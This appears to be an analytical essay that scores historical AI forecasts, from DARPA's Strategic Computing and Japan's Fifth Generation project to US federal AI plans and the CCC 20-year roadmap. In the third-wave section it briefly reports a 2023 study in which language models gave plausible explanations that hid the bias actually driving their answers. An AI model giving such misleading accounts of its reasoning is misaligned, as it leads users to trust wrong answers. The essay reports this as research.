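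Battle management went much better. DARPA divided it into several projects, including one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. Developers installed a prototype in a room near the operations centre in 1986, fed it the same data the staff received, and changed it as naval officers found faults. One of its expert systems tracked which ships were ready and helped the staff decide where to send them. By 1987 it could do what had been 15 hours of planning work in about 90 minutes.

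The information arrived as text and numbers, which helped because the software did not need computer vision. The result was also smaller than the plan. Roland and Shiman list five expert systems that the fleet was supposed to get, and two were fully operational by the late 1980s. DARPA had described a system that would infer the enemy's intentions, simulate each possible response, write the operation plan and then revise its own rules after the battle.

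### Speech and parallel computers

By 1987, a Carnegie Mellon system recognised 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy, a year ahead of the target. By late 1989, the university's Sphinx system could recognise as many words from any speaker with 94% accuracy in nearly real time. A commercial system, Dragon Dictate, recognised 30,000 words, but it had to adapt to its user and handled only 30 words a minute.

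The speech programme met its 1,000-word target early, missed the cockpit target and at best half met the 10,000-word target. Accounts of these results do not fully agree. The Good Science Project treats the programme as a success, and Roland and Shiman conclude that it "met or exceeded" the goals of 1983, but their own chapter on these years reports that the systems could not yet handle a noisy, stressful environment or natural grammar. By then the programme's manager was aiming for 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993, half the vocabulary that DARPA had promised for 1992.

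The computers DARPA funded were impressive but late. It paid for the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors, and for Intel's Touchstone series, which used fewer and more powerful ones. In March 1991 the Connection Machine's maker claimed a world speed record of 5.2 billion calculations a second, about 0.5% of the trillion DARPA wanted by the end of the decade. Intel passed a trillion in December 1996 with ASCI Red, a supercomputer for the Energy Department that descended from Touchstone. That was 13.1 years after the plan. If "the end of the decade" meant the end of 1990, DARPA had allowed 7.2 years, so the timing ratio is 1.8.

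### The marks, then and now

The table gives each main target two capability marks, one for its due date and one for December 2026. The Pilot's Associate and the battle manager had no single deadline, so the table uses 1993, the year the programme ended.

| Target | Due | Capability when due | Capability in 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-word speech, adapting to the speaker | 1988 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
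| 200 words in a cockpit, any speaker | 1989 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-word speech, any speaker | 1992 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A trillion operations a second | 1990 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle: 50 km on roads at up to 50 km/h, and 20 km through woods | 1990 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pilot's Associate | 1993 | 0.25 | 0.5 | – |
| Battle management | 1993 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.32** | **0.86** | |

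Several of these marks are debatable. The cockpit target gets 0.75 because the Eurofighter Typhoon takes spoken commands, but only with a system that learns each pilot's voice. AI has flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights, and software that holds a spoken conversation is now common, but air forces have not publicly fielded the combined assistant that DARPA described. The average also depends on which targets are counted. The table leaves out the vehicle's easier 1985 and 1986 milestones, which it passed. Adding them raises the average at the due dates from 0.32 to 0.47.

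The vehicle took longest. The first convincing sign that the 1990 milestone was within reach came in October 2005, when a Stanford University car won a DARPA race by driving a 212 km desert course in just under seven hours. That was 22 years after the 1983 plan, which had allowed 7.2 years, so the timing ratio is about 3.

The route marks are low for speech because DARPA expected to recognize it using stored templates of words and explicit knowledge of how people pronounce them. Speech recognition instead succeeded with the hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another, and later with neural networks. DARPA did ask for automatic ways of acquiring knowledge about speech, so a mark of 0 would be too harsh. The plan mentioned systems that learn from experience, but as a future extension of "information fusion", one of the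 least developed abilities on its list.

DARPA's 1983 plan correctly predicted that future computers would have to rely heavily on parallel computing, with many processors working at once. It also proposed the systolic array, a grid of simple processors that pass data along in waves, and DARPA funded Carnegie Mellon to build one. Google's specialised AI chips use the same arrangement.

### Was it a failure?

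Roland and Shiman put the cost at $1,000,417,775.68, from accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. They judge that the programme failed "for want of connection". Its researchers produced components, some of them very good, but nobody joined them into intelligent machines. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. When DARPA realised it would not achieve machine intelligence, it turned to high-performance computing and quietly dropped the original goal without an accounting to Congress.

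DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, and the historians never got full access to the agency's records, so they had reason to be annoyed with it. They still concluded that the programme probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. They also wrote that it was hard to see how the plan could have succeeded, because nobody can schedule when to join parts that have yet to be invented.

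Defenders of the programme think this is the wrong test. They argue that the applications were meant to advance research and expose its weaknesses, and that they did so even when the final machine never appeared. The Good Science Project makes this case for the Pilot's Associate. Defenders also point to DART, a planning tool that the Army used in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. People have said that DART alone repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the programme. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without giving a calculation to support it.

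The programme deserves much more credit in some fields than in others. It has a strong claim in parallel computing, because DARPA paid for the leading machines and one line of them reached the target. However, the processors that now train most AI systems came largely from video-game graphics and would probably exist without the programme. In speech, much of the statistical groundwork dates from the 1970s, and some of it was done while DARPA had cut its own funding for the subject. The programme's most distinctive contribution may have been a standard collection of recorded speech and regular contests on it, which let researchers see whose method worked.

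The credit for driverless cars belongs mainly to the Navlab and the people around it. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team in 2005, had worked at Carnegie Mellon, as had several of the engineers who started Google's driverless car project. But robot taxis are only distantly related to the eight-wheeled vehicle funded by an $11 million contract, and other groups, notably Ernst Dickmanns's in Munich, were driving cars by computer vision in the 1980s without DARPA's money.

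The plan was a poor forecast, which its defenders do not really dispute. It looks respectable as an investment, with the best returns in the lowest layers, where DARPA had promised the armed forces the least.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project relied even more heavily on one method than DARPA did. Its planners wanted computers that could draw 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, and they hoped for machine translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. The prospect alarmed Congress, and Roland and Shiman count it among the reasons DARPA got its money.

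By 1992 the project had spent roughly $400 million and built parallel machines with up to 512 processors, which reached about the lower end of the speed target. Hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap and most programmers did not use the project's logic languages. Faster inference also did not give a machine the knowledge it needed to translate or converse. The trade ministry offered the software free to anyone. Roland and Shiman credit the project with building up Japanese computer research but find that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade.

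The translation goal would score close to 0 on capability in 1992 and 1 now. It would score 0 or close to it on route, because today's translation systems learn from enormous amounts of text. DARPA funded several kinds of computer and several kinds of AI, so it still had other lines of work when expert systems disappointed.

### The three waves and AI Next

John Launchbury ran DARPA's information office in 2016 and sat on the task force that wrote that year's federal plan. The plan divided AI's history into waves and suggested that the field might be entering a third. Launchbury explained the scheme more fully in a talk released in early 2017. He said rule-based first-wave systems reason well about narrow problems but can't learn. Statistical second-wave systems, which he called "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", classify and predict well but have little ability to reason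 or use context.

Third-wave systems would build models that explain how things in the world work. Launchbury's example was handwriting. A second-wave system might need 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn to recognise written digits, while a system with a model of how a hand moves a pen might need only one or two, and could explain why a mark looked more like a 4 than a 9.

The AI Next campaign funded this idea. DARPA already had more than 20 programmes to advance AI and some 60 that applied it, and it grouped many of them under the campaign. It also set up a fast track for small projects, which could get up to $1 million within 90 days of the call for proposals. Two of the campaign's best-known programmes, Explainable AI and Lifelong Learning Machines, had started in 2017, so part of AI Next was work already under way.

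**Explainable AI** began from an apparent trade-off in which the most accurate learning systems were also the hardest to understand. DARPA paid 11 teams to build systems that could explain themselves, either by finding meaning inside neural networks or by using models that people could read. The programme ended in 2021, and that year David Gunning, who had started it, and colleagues at DARPA published a retrospective drawing on experiments with about 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The retrospective found no single technique that suited every user and task. The programme left a public toolkit of code and data.

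DARPA's **Lifelong Learning Machines** programme aimed to build systems that keep learning while in use, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones. The teams tested their systems in simulated driving and flying and in video games, and agreed on five measures, such as how well a system kept its old skills and whether those skills helped it learn new ones. Results varied by system and by measure, and the programme produced no general solution. The memory features that chat assistants later gained do not solve the problem either, because they leave the network unchanged.

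Half of Machine Common Sense, announced a month after AI Next, aimed to reproduce what infants know about objects, places and other people by 18 months. The other half aimed to build a system that could answer everyday questions after reading the web. For this second half, researchers wrote tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an ordinary scene. In 2019 people scored about 95% on it and the best language model scored under 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95% in March 2023. The infant half was less successful. In 2021 a New York University team showed learning systems short animations of shapes moving towards goals, copied from experiments on babies, and found that the systems did not form the expectations that babies do.

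### Did the third wave arrive?

Much of what Launchbury wanted now exists. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and it uses context far better than any system available in 2017. A capability mark of 0.75 for adapting to new situations seems fair.

Explanation deserves a lower score, perhaps 0.5. Any chat assistant will give reasons for its answer, but they may not be the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models started to favour A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. DARPA had asked for explanations that tell the user when to trust a system, but these encouraged trust in wrong answers.

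The route mark is about 0.25. Language models learn statistical patterns from data, which makes them second-wave systems by DARPA's definition, and they became adaptable by training on vastly more data than the systems Launchbury had criticised for needing too much. A model can now learn from one or two examples, as in the handwriting example, but it can do so because it has already seen billions of others. DARPA expected people to design systems around explanatory models, and the companies that built language models mostly did not, although some researchers have found evidence that these networks contain something like a model of the world. DARPA deserves some credit for anticipating hybrids such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, which solved olympiad geometry problems by combining a language model with a program that makes strict logical deductions.

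DARPA has not announced that the third wave arrived or that pursuing it was a mistake. In 2023 it launched a successor to the 2018 plan, called AI Forward, to find research that would lead to trustworthy systems for national security. It organised the work around the theory of what AI can do, engineering that makes systems behave predictably outside the laboratory, and cooperation between people and machines. By then companies were spending far more on large models than DARPA could, and the agency concentrated on whether the armed forces could rely on those models.

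## The US federal research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

The federal AI research plans contain few forecasts and almost no dates. They set priorities for every agency that funds AI research, without directing any agency's work. DARPA could include speeds and dates in its 1983 plan because it meant to pay for particular machines.

### A funding rule that needed a forecast

The work was done through Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), the federal office that coordinates computing research. In 2016 several of its working groups dealt partly with AI, but none coordinated AI research across agencies. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research fund, led the task force. Its members drew on agencies' spending figures, public comments and public meetings.

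The plans were meant to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund. The National Science and Technology Council put two kinds of work in that category: applications with no large consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection, and research that might take decades to pay off. One of its examples was a government-funded DARPA programme on software assistants that learn from their users. Industry took over once a product was in sight. A company called Siri formed in 2007 to sell the results, and Apple bought it in 2010.

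To apply this rule, officials have to forecast what companies will not fund. The task force listed "general-purpose" AI, meaning systems as flexible as a person across many kinds of thinking, among its priorities for federal money. But when the plan came out, Google already owned DeepMind and OpenAI was ten months old, and both labs had stated that their aim was general AI. Industry went on to spend far more on this research than the government did, so the task force's most consequential guess about industry was wrong.

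In partial defence of the Council, its 2019 update pointed out that neural networks for recognising images grew out of federal grants in the late 1980s, when there was too little data and computing power for them to work well. That supports patient public funding in general, but it doesn't show that officials in 2016 could tell which research would need it next.

### Marking the 2016 plan

The firmest statements in the 2016 plan are its assumptions about the future. The Council also wrote that most AI systems "will collaborate with humans" rather than replace them. The plan has several pages of hopes as well, nearly all phrased with "can" or "may". The table marks some of the firmer statements and some of the hopes. Hardly any of them named a technical method, so they get no route marks.

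| Statement | Wording | Capability mark, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more sophisticated and widespread | Assumption | 1 |
| AI has a growing effect on society | Assumption | 1 |
| Industry invests more in AI | Assumption | 1 |
| Employers compete for scarce AI experts | Assumption | 1 |
| Most AI systems work with people, for the best results | "will" | 0.5 |
| Automated tutors adapt to each student | "can" | 0.75 |
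| Software analyses case law and drafts legal arguments | "can", "may" | 1 |
| Software supports diagnosis, predicts drugs' effects and helps tailor them to patients | "can" | 0.5 |
| AI reads papers, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes software | "can" | 0.75 |
| AI translates speech in real time | "can" | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.85** |

The four assumptions were easy to get right, since anyone who predicted in 2016 that current trends would continue would also have scored 1 on each. The table leaves out a fifth assumption, that industry would underfund some important research, because the Council did not say which research or how much funding would be enough.

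The claim about collaboration was riskier. One result elsewhere in the plan fits the claim, although the Council cited that result to show the value of basic research. It came from a 2016 contest in finding breast cancer on microscope slides. The best AI system made errors on 7.5% of the images and a pathologist on 3.5%, but combining their judgements cut the error rate to 0.5%. But in 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to help where people outperformed the AI, as the pathologist had, and to hurt where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, the Council's claim gets weaker as AI improves. The summary of the 2019 update dropped the claim and instead asked for AI systems that "complement and augment human capabilities".

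The other marks need some explanation:

- **Tutoring.** The education charity Khan Academy released a tutor built on a language model in March 2023, and general chat assistants can teach most school subjects. But access is not universal, and students don't always learn more. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2024 that Turkish high-school students with an ordinary chat assistant did much better on practice problems, then scored 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm.
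- **Law.** Software now drafts arguments routinely, and sometimes badly. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The Council had only hoped for legal arguments of "increasing sophistication", so the capability mark is still 1.
- **Medicine.** US regulators had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Drugs tailored to one patient remain rare, and nobody can predict a new drug's effects well enough to skip clinical trials.
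- **Science.** AI does the reading, reasoning and programming on this list very well. Robotic experiments are further behind. According to the Wilson Center, the National Science Foundation has announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, which suggests that such laboratories are not yet routine.

### What the missing dates do to the score

Judged by what exists in 2026, the 2016 plan averages 0.85 and DARPA's 1983 targets average 0.86. DARPA's targets had deadlines, and their average at those deadlines was only 0.32. The 2016 plan lacks the deadlines needed to calculate an equivalent figure. For example, a statement that tutors "can" become available has no date by which it could be proved wrong, so its score can only rise as technology improves.

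The closest thing to a deadline is a remark that long-term research can pay off "in 5 years, 10 years, or more". If we treat both figures as deadlines for the five hopes at the bottom of the table, the first falls in October 2021, before chat assistants were widely used. Reasonable marks at that point would be 0.25 for tutoring, 0.5 for law, 0.25 for medicine, 0.5 for science and 0.75 for translation, which average 0.45. The average rises to 0.80 by October 2026, so the Council would look like a mediocre forecaster with the five-year deadline and a good one with the ten-year deadline.

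Excluding hedged statements makes a similar difference. Mullins's lexicon would exclude the statements with "may", and probably those with "can", leaving the four assumptions and the claim about collaboration, which average 0.9. The score rises because most of the remaining statements are among those that took the least foresight.

### General AI, "still decades away"

The task force wrote that researchers had reached no general consensus, but that most believed general AI was "still decades away". *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's companion report for a wider audience, took a firmer position, agreeing with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also cited a survey in which half the researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The companion report got more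 press than the research plan, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2016).

This was probably right about opinion in 2016. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on which of the research plan's two definitions of general AI is used. The looser one is AI that "functions well across a variety of cognitive domains". GPT-4 arguably met it in March 2023, 6.4 years after the plan. If it did, and "decades" means at least 20 years, the timing ratio is 0.32 and the forecast was badly wrong. The stricter definition requires the versatility of human intelligence, including the ability to keep learning from experience. People still disagree about whether any system meets it. If none does, the minimum ratio so far is 0.51, and the forecast could still turn out to be right.

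The distinction between narrow and general AI now fits AI systems poorly. The task force wrote that narrow systems would need "a significant re-engineering effort" to do anything beyond their original task. A language model can translate, write code and prove theorems without being rebuilt for each, whether or not it counts as general AI.

The task force also had evidence that suggested a faster timetable. It listed the years in which AI first beat people at six tasks: chess in 1997, trivia in 2011, Atari games in 2013, image and speech recognition in 2015 and Go in 2016. It observed that the pace "appears to be increasing". Deriving a date from six selected events, all of them narrow tasks, would have been rash. But the task force could have told readers that this pattern suggested faster progress than the researchers expected.

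In June 2019 the Council republished the sentence about general AI unchanged. Read literally, this moved the forecast three years later, because the sentence still put general AI decades away. If the forecast had given a date, officials would have had to decide whether they still believed it.

### What language systems could not yet do

The 2016 plan was much more specific about language. It noted that speech recognition worked for fluent English in quiet surroundings but could not handle noise, heavy accents, children, people with speech impairments or sign languages. The plan also called for systems that could converse in real time, infer what a person wanted, adjust their style to the situation, recover from misunderstandings and transfer easily from one language to another.

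This is a good list of problems, and by December 2026 AI can do most of what it describes. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual recordings, which handled accents and background noise much better than earlier systems. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model that could hold a spoken conversation with hardly any delay. AI is still weak at sign language, and recognisers make more errors with children's speech and impaired speech. A capability mark of 0.75 seems right for the whole list.

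The route mark is about 0.5. The task force credited recent progress in language to data-driven machine learning, which proved to be the right approach. But it also wanted "structured domain knowledge" that language systems could consult, and separate models for emotion, attitude and implied meaning. Language models learned most of this from ordinary text.

### How the plan changed in 2019 and 2023

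The 2019 update reprints nearly all of the 2016 text, with a shaded box of new material above each strategy. Officials warned that some of the original details "may have become out of date" but corrected only a few of them, in footnotes. In 2023 they combined old and new text under new headings.

| Strategy | 2016 | Added or changed in 2019 | Added or changed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Perception, robots, general-purpose AI, theory | More work beyond machine learning | "Responsible" research; risks of generative AI; energy use |
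| 2. People working with AI | Interfaces, language, support for human decisions | The future of work | Misuse by people; no separate heading for language |
| 3. Ethics, law and society | Fairness, transparency, ethical reasoning | Trustworthiness | Equity; broader effects on society |
| 4. Safety and security | Explanation, testing, security, long-term safety | More on attacks against AI systems | Regrouped under two headings |
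| 5. Shared data and test environments | Open datasets and software | Privacy; access to federal data | Shared computing resources |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Common tests and testbeds | Standards for trustworthy AI | Auditing and monitoring |
| 7. Workforce | Study the shortage of experts | Training; loss of academics to industry | Regional and foreign talent; federal staff |
| 8. Partnerships with industry | – | New | More varied partners |
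| 9. International collaboration | – | A brief call to work with allies | New |

Language models are the best test of whether the updates anticipated developments or followed them. Google researchers described BERT in October 2018, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Both models learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, and BERT quickly beat earlier systems on a wide range of language tests. The box on long-term research in the June 2019 update mentions neither. Its examples of recent progress are classifying genes, managing radio frequencies, interpreting medical images and grading cancers. The update lists natural language processing among the "other core areas" that needed research "beyond" machine learning, although machine learning already dominated that field.

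The summary of the 2023 update, published six months after ChatGPT's release and almost three years after GPT-3's, mentions generative AI as a source of risks. With language models, companies built the product first and the government then looked for research to do on it, which reversed the order of events in the Siri example.

Agencies were still choosing long-term projects in reasoning, knowledge and dialogue, and they needed to know that language models might soon change all three. The Council could reply that it had deliberately left language models to industry. This is a fair point about funding, since a federal agency had little reason to duplicate Google's work in 2019, but it is a less convincing defence of the plan's foresight.

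Other additions also followed events. Officials added the eighth strategy because private spending was growing quickly and many commenters had asked for closer work with companies. They added the ninth after many other governments had set up their own AI programmes.

The Council's record is better on fairness and measurement. In 2019 it called its predecessor's work "prescient", partly for having named privacy, fairness and transparency as research subjects. Research on fairness did grow quickly after 2016, but the task force was joining an existing debate, since critics had already found racial bias in software that courts used to predict reoffending. The Council's other reason was that countries around the world had issued similar plans, which shows that the plan was influential or fashionable but not that it was right.

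The 2019 update warned that new standards were arriving faster than new tests of whether AI was trustworthy. Governments later had to build such tests in a hurry. The 2016 plan had also asked for benchmarks, though its examples were search engines, face recognition and rescue robots.

### What outsiders thought in 2018

Before the 2019 update, officials collected public comments that show how informed readers saw the 2016 plan at the time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reviewed it strategy by strategy, in comments included in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018).

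AAAI called the plan "a significant document" and suggested no change of direction. It asked for more money over a longer period, and for programmes to fund research across disciplines. Its list of unsolved problems began with common sense, the everyday knowledge about the world that all people have. It wrote that hand-coded databases and supervised learning from text had "so far failed" to provide this knowledge, and it asked for labelled collections of everyday situations that machines could learn from.

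AAAI dated its response October 26, 2018, two weeks after the BERT paper appeared. It was right about the methods it named, but language models learned a great deal of common sense from unlabelled text, and within five years GPT-4 matched people on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes that DARPA's programme had produced. AAAI also wrote that the challenges of understanding intelligent behaviour were unlikely to yield to "existing funding programs or industry research projects". If those challenges include common sense and conversation, industry projects proved it wrong. The society's leaders were as well placed as anyone to foresee language models, which makes it harder to blame the Council's officials for missing them.

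AAAI also told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. These comments would not have supported an official who doubted the phrase "still decades away".

MITRE (2018), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, was more critical. It found the plan "technically accurate" but thought the wording had "limited its effectiveness". Its main complaint was that the Council had explicitly declined to set research agendas for individual agencies. MITRE wanted the strategies turned into specific outcomes, each with a lead agency, regular progress checks and backing in the budget. It did not ask for forecasts, but a plan with such outcomes would have been far easier to compare with what happened.

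MITRE also compared public and private spending on AI. Federal spending had grown by over 40% since 2015, from $1.1 billion to just over $1.5 billion. American venture capitalists had invested about $6 billion in 2017, four times as much, and that excluded large companies' internal spending. MITRE estimated that the salaries of Microsoft's 5,000 AI staff alone would roughly equal the government's investment. It concluded that the government was "neither the intellectual leader nor predominant sponsor" of AI research. This was probably the best guide to the next eight years among everything outsiders told the Council in these two responses.

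Some of MITRE's other advice has held up well. It asked for research on how people would relate to AI that behaved like a person, and warned that users might treat such systems as people "even while understanding they are not". It also asked whether AI companions would relieve or worsen loneliness. These questions became pressing once hundreds of millions of people were using chat assistants. MITRE's suggestion to adapt roads and other infrastructure so that AI could read them more easily has mattered less so far, because robot taxis mostly drive on ordinary streets.

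The Council took MITRE's advice on partnerships but not on outcomes. The 2019 update's opening letter repeats that the plan "does not define specific research agendas". NITRD did publish a record of agencies' work under the plans, the *2016–2019 Progress Report*, and the 2023 update has a section on evaluating how agencies carry out the plan.

### A promised fourth plan, and an audit of a different one

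In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan, with a horizon of three to five years. The AI Action Plan that July referred to a "forthcoming" research plan, which the White House science office would lead. As of December 2026, the 2023 update still seems to be the latest edition. The Wilson Center's review of the Action Plan's first year, which runs to August 27, 2026, mentions several other science and technology strategies but no new AI research plan. This is weak evidence, since a single review could have left it out.

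We can use the same review's counts to score execution, as opposed to foresight. Suppose each of the seven completed recommendations scores 1, each of the 54 partly implemented ones 0.5, and each of the nine in progress 0.25. If the 33 that the auditors could not verify score 0, the average is 0.35. If we leave those 33 out, it is 0.52. Some of the unverified work may be secret, so the true score could be higher than 0.35, but leaving out unverified recommendations would also benefit a government that published less about its failures.

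The auditors found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something. The Commerce Department set up a programme to export American AI and received 78 applications, but had not publicly named any packages it would support. Officials had chosen sites for data centres and opened funding for the electricity grid, but the auditors found no completed data centres or new power supply that they could attribute to the plan. A federal scheme to share computing power and data did better, with more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The government had not created the financial market for computing power that the Action Plan proposed, but in August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to build something related.

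The 2016 plan would do quite well in an audit of this kind. Its first recommendation was a framework to coordinate research across agencies, and by 2019 the government had a committee of agency heads, a subcommittee to maintain the plan and a working group of programme managers. However, the update these groups then produced left out language models.

The Action Plan is based on the forecast, as summarized by the Wilson Center, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits for decades. The auditors did not test this forecast, and no one will be able to for many years.

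## The 20-year roadmap of the US research community, 2019

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) published its 20-year roadmap in August 2019. Unlike the federal plans, which have no deadlines to check, it has about 110 dated milestones. The first third of them were due in August 2024.

### Three workshops and three themes

The CCC decided in the summer of 2018 that AI should have a roadmap like the one robotics researchers had written in 2009, according to *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (Douglas, 2020), an account of a conference session about the project. The CCC held three two-day workshops that winter. Some sessions started from a social need, such as cheaper health care, and others from a technical problem. The leaders of each workshop edited a report and sent it to the participants, and in May 2019 the CCC circulated a full draft for comment. Most of the listed participants were academics. Some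 were from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple, but none were from OpenAI or DeepMind.

Each workshop had a theme:

- **Integrated intelligence.** AI programs in 2019 mostly did one thing each. The contributors wanted a science of combining abilities such as language, planning and memory in a single system that could adapt to one person or organisation. They also wanted knowledge repositories, large stores of facts in a form that a program can reason over directly.
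- **Meaningful interaction.** This covered communication through speech, gesture and sensors, teamwork between people and machines, online discussion, and trust.
- **Self-aware learning.** Systems would know the limits of what they had learned, learn causes as well as correlations, keep working as the world changed, and control robots.

Gil and Selman illustrated the themes with 18 short stories about the future. In one, a mosquito-borne disease breaks out in 2031, AI systems direct dozens of robotic laboratories, and the disease is under control within days of a vaccine being discovered. The stories illustrate the purpose of the research, so it would be unfair to judge them as forecasts. The forecasts are in 37 "ladders", each with a goal for 2040 and three milestones on the way, usually at 5, 10 and 15 years, though a few ladders put the last milestone at 20 years.

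### Nine ladders, chosen by rule

Many milestones are too vague to score. For example, "AI systems will combine a broad spectrum of components and learning mechanisms" could describe almost any large program. The table therefore covers only the nine ladders, out of 37, in which at least one milestone gives a percentage or names a specific input that someone could give a machine, such as a film, a textbook or the voice of a deaf person. The excluded ladders include those on conversation, values, user control and persuasion.

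The rule probably makes the roadmap look more accurate than it was. Most of the things the milestones name are meant to be read, watched or heard, and language models are good at producing such things.

Numbers in brackets are timing ratios, shown only for milestones with a full capability mark and for overdue five-year milestones. For later milestones that don't yet have a full mark, the minimum ratio is 0.73 for ten-year milestones, 0.49 for 15-year milestones and 0.37 for 20-year milestones.

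| Ladder | 5-year milestone, August 2024 | 5-year milestone, December 2026 | 10-year milestone, December 2026 | Last milestone, December 2026 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintenance | 0.25 | 0.5 (at least 1.47) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Causal models of science | 1 | 1 (0.72) | 1 (0.51) | 1 (0.43) | 0 |
| Reasoning over facts and films | 0.5 | 1 (1.10) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Knowledge repositories | 1 | 1 (1.00) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
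| Sensors and diverse speakers | 1 | 1 (0.83) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Emotions, in life and in stories | 1 | 1 (0.72) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Claims in online discussion | 1 | 1 (0.94) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Robot skills, then textbooks | 0.5 | 1 (1.26) | 1 (0.36) | 1 (0.41) | 0.75 |
| Handling objects | 0.5 | 0.75 (at least 1.47) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.44** |

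### School science, films and stores of facts

The 20-year roadmap predicted that AI would use increasingly advanced causal models, which represent what causes what. Within five years, models at elementary-school level would help to link evidence with open questions. Within ten, high-school models would let AI read and analyse scientific papers. Within 15, models for several professions would support AI systems that worked as collaborators.

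A month after the roadmap came out, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, reported that its program Aristo had answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. The contributors wanted more than a program that could pass an exam, so the table instead uses the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 got 96% on a difficult set of school science questions and could also discuss what evidence would settle a question. In September 2024 Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, another non-profit, tested a program called PaperQA2 against biologists with doctorates. It matched or beat them at finding and summarising research papers, and experts agreed with 70% of the contradictions it found between papers. By the end of 2025 programmers and mathematicians were using AI as a collaborator.

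All three milestones therefore came early, but the route mark is 0 because the contributors wanted a shared repository of explicit causal models, and none of these systems had one. Language models learned about cause and effect mainly from text.

Progress through the roadmap's reasoning milestones was supposed to depend heavily on analogy and abduction, which is reasoning to the best explanation, as when a driver sees a wet windscreen and infers rain. The five-year milestone was for AI to reason reliably across stores of up to a billion facts to support decisions. OpenAI's "deep research" tool came close enough in February 2025, six months late. It worked through hundreds of web pages, images and documents to answer a single question, although the web is a much messier source than the contributors had in mind.

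The ten-year milestone is half met. Image-recognition networks can distinguish tens of thousands of concepts, but the roadmap called for a system that builds up its concepts a few at a time and maintains them. Most networks still learn theirs in a single large training run.

The roadmap predicted that at 15 years AI would understand "long complex sequences of events with many actors (e.g., a movie)". In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model answering questions about a 44-minute Buster Keaton film. In June 2025 Emmanouil Zaranis and colleagues tested whether models could tell true statements from false ones about more than 50 full-length films, and the best models did much worse than people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the mark of 0.75 may be too low. The route mark is 0.25 because language models can solve analogy puzzles, although nobody programmed them to use analogy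 or abduction.

The roadmap emphasized **knowledge repositories** and set a five-year goal of having AI build them from raw text, images and tables. On August 6, 2024, exactly five years after the roadmap's release, OpenAI gave developers a way to make its models return facts from text or a picture in any fixed format. Microsoft researchers had already published GraphRAG, a method that uses a language model to extract people, places and relationships from documents and assemble them into a graph. The timing ratio of 1.00 is partly luck, since choosing a different system would shift the date by some months.

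Within ten years, the repositories were to grow continuously, include large collections of common-sense knowledge, and check themselves. In 2021 Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write 6.5 million statements about everyday causes and effects. After filtering, these were more accurate than a collection written by people. This reversed the contributors' expectation that AI would get its common sense from such collections. Repositories that check themselves are further off. Elon Musk's company xAI has used its own model to generate and expand an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, since October 2025, but reviewers soon found that it cited unreliable websites.

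### Voices, emotions and arguments

The milestone about diverse speakers belongs to a series on "plug and play" sensors. The contributors imagined systems that could accept any new sensor as a module and keep working if one failed. The five-year milestone was a system that learns from several kinds of realistic data and uses them in real tasks. ChatGPT met it in September 2023, when users could first show it pictures and speak to it.

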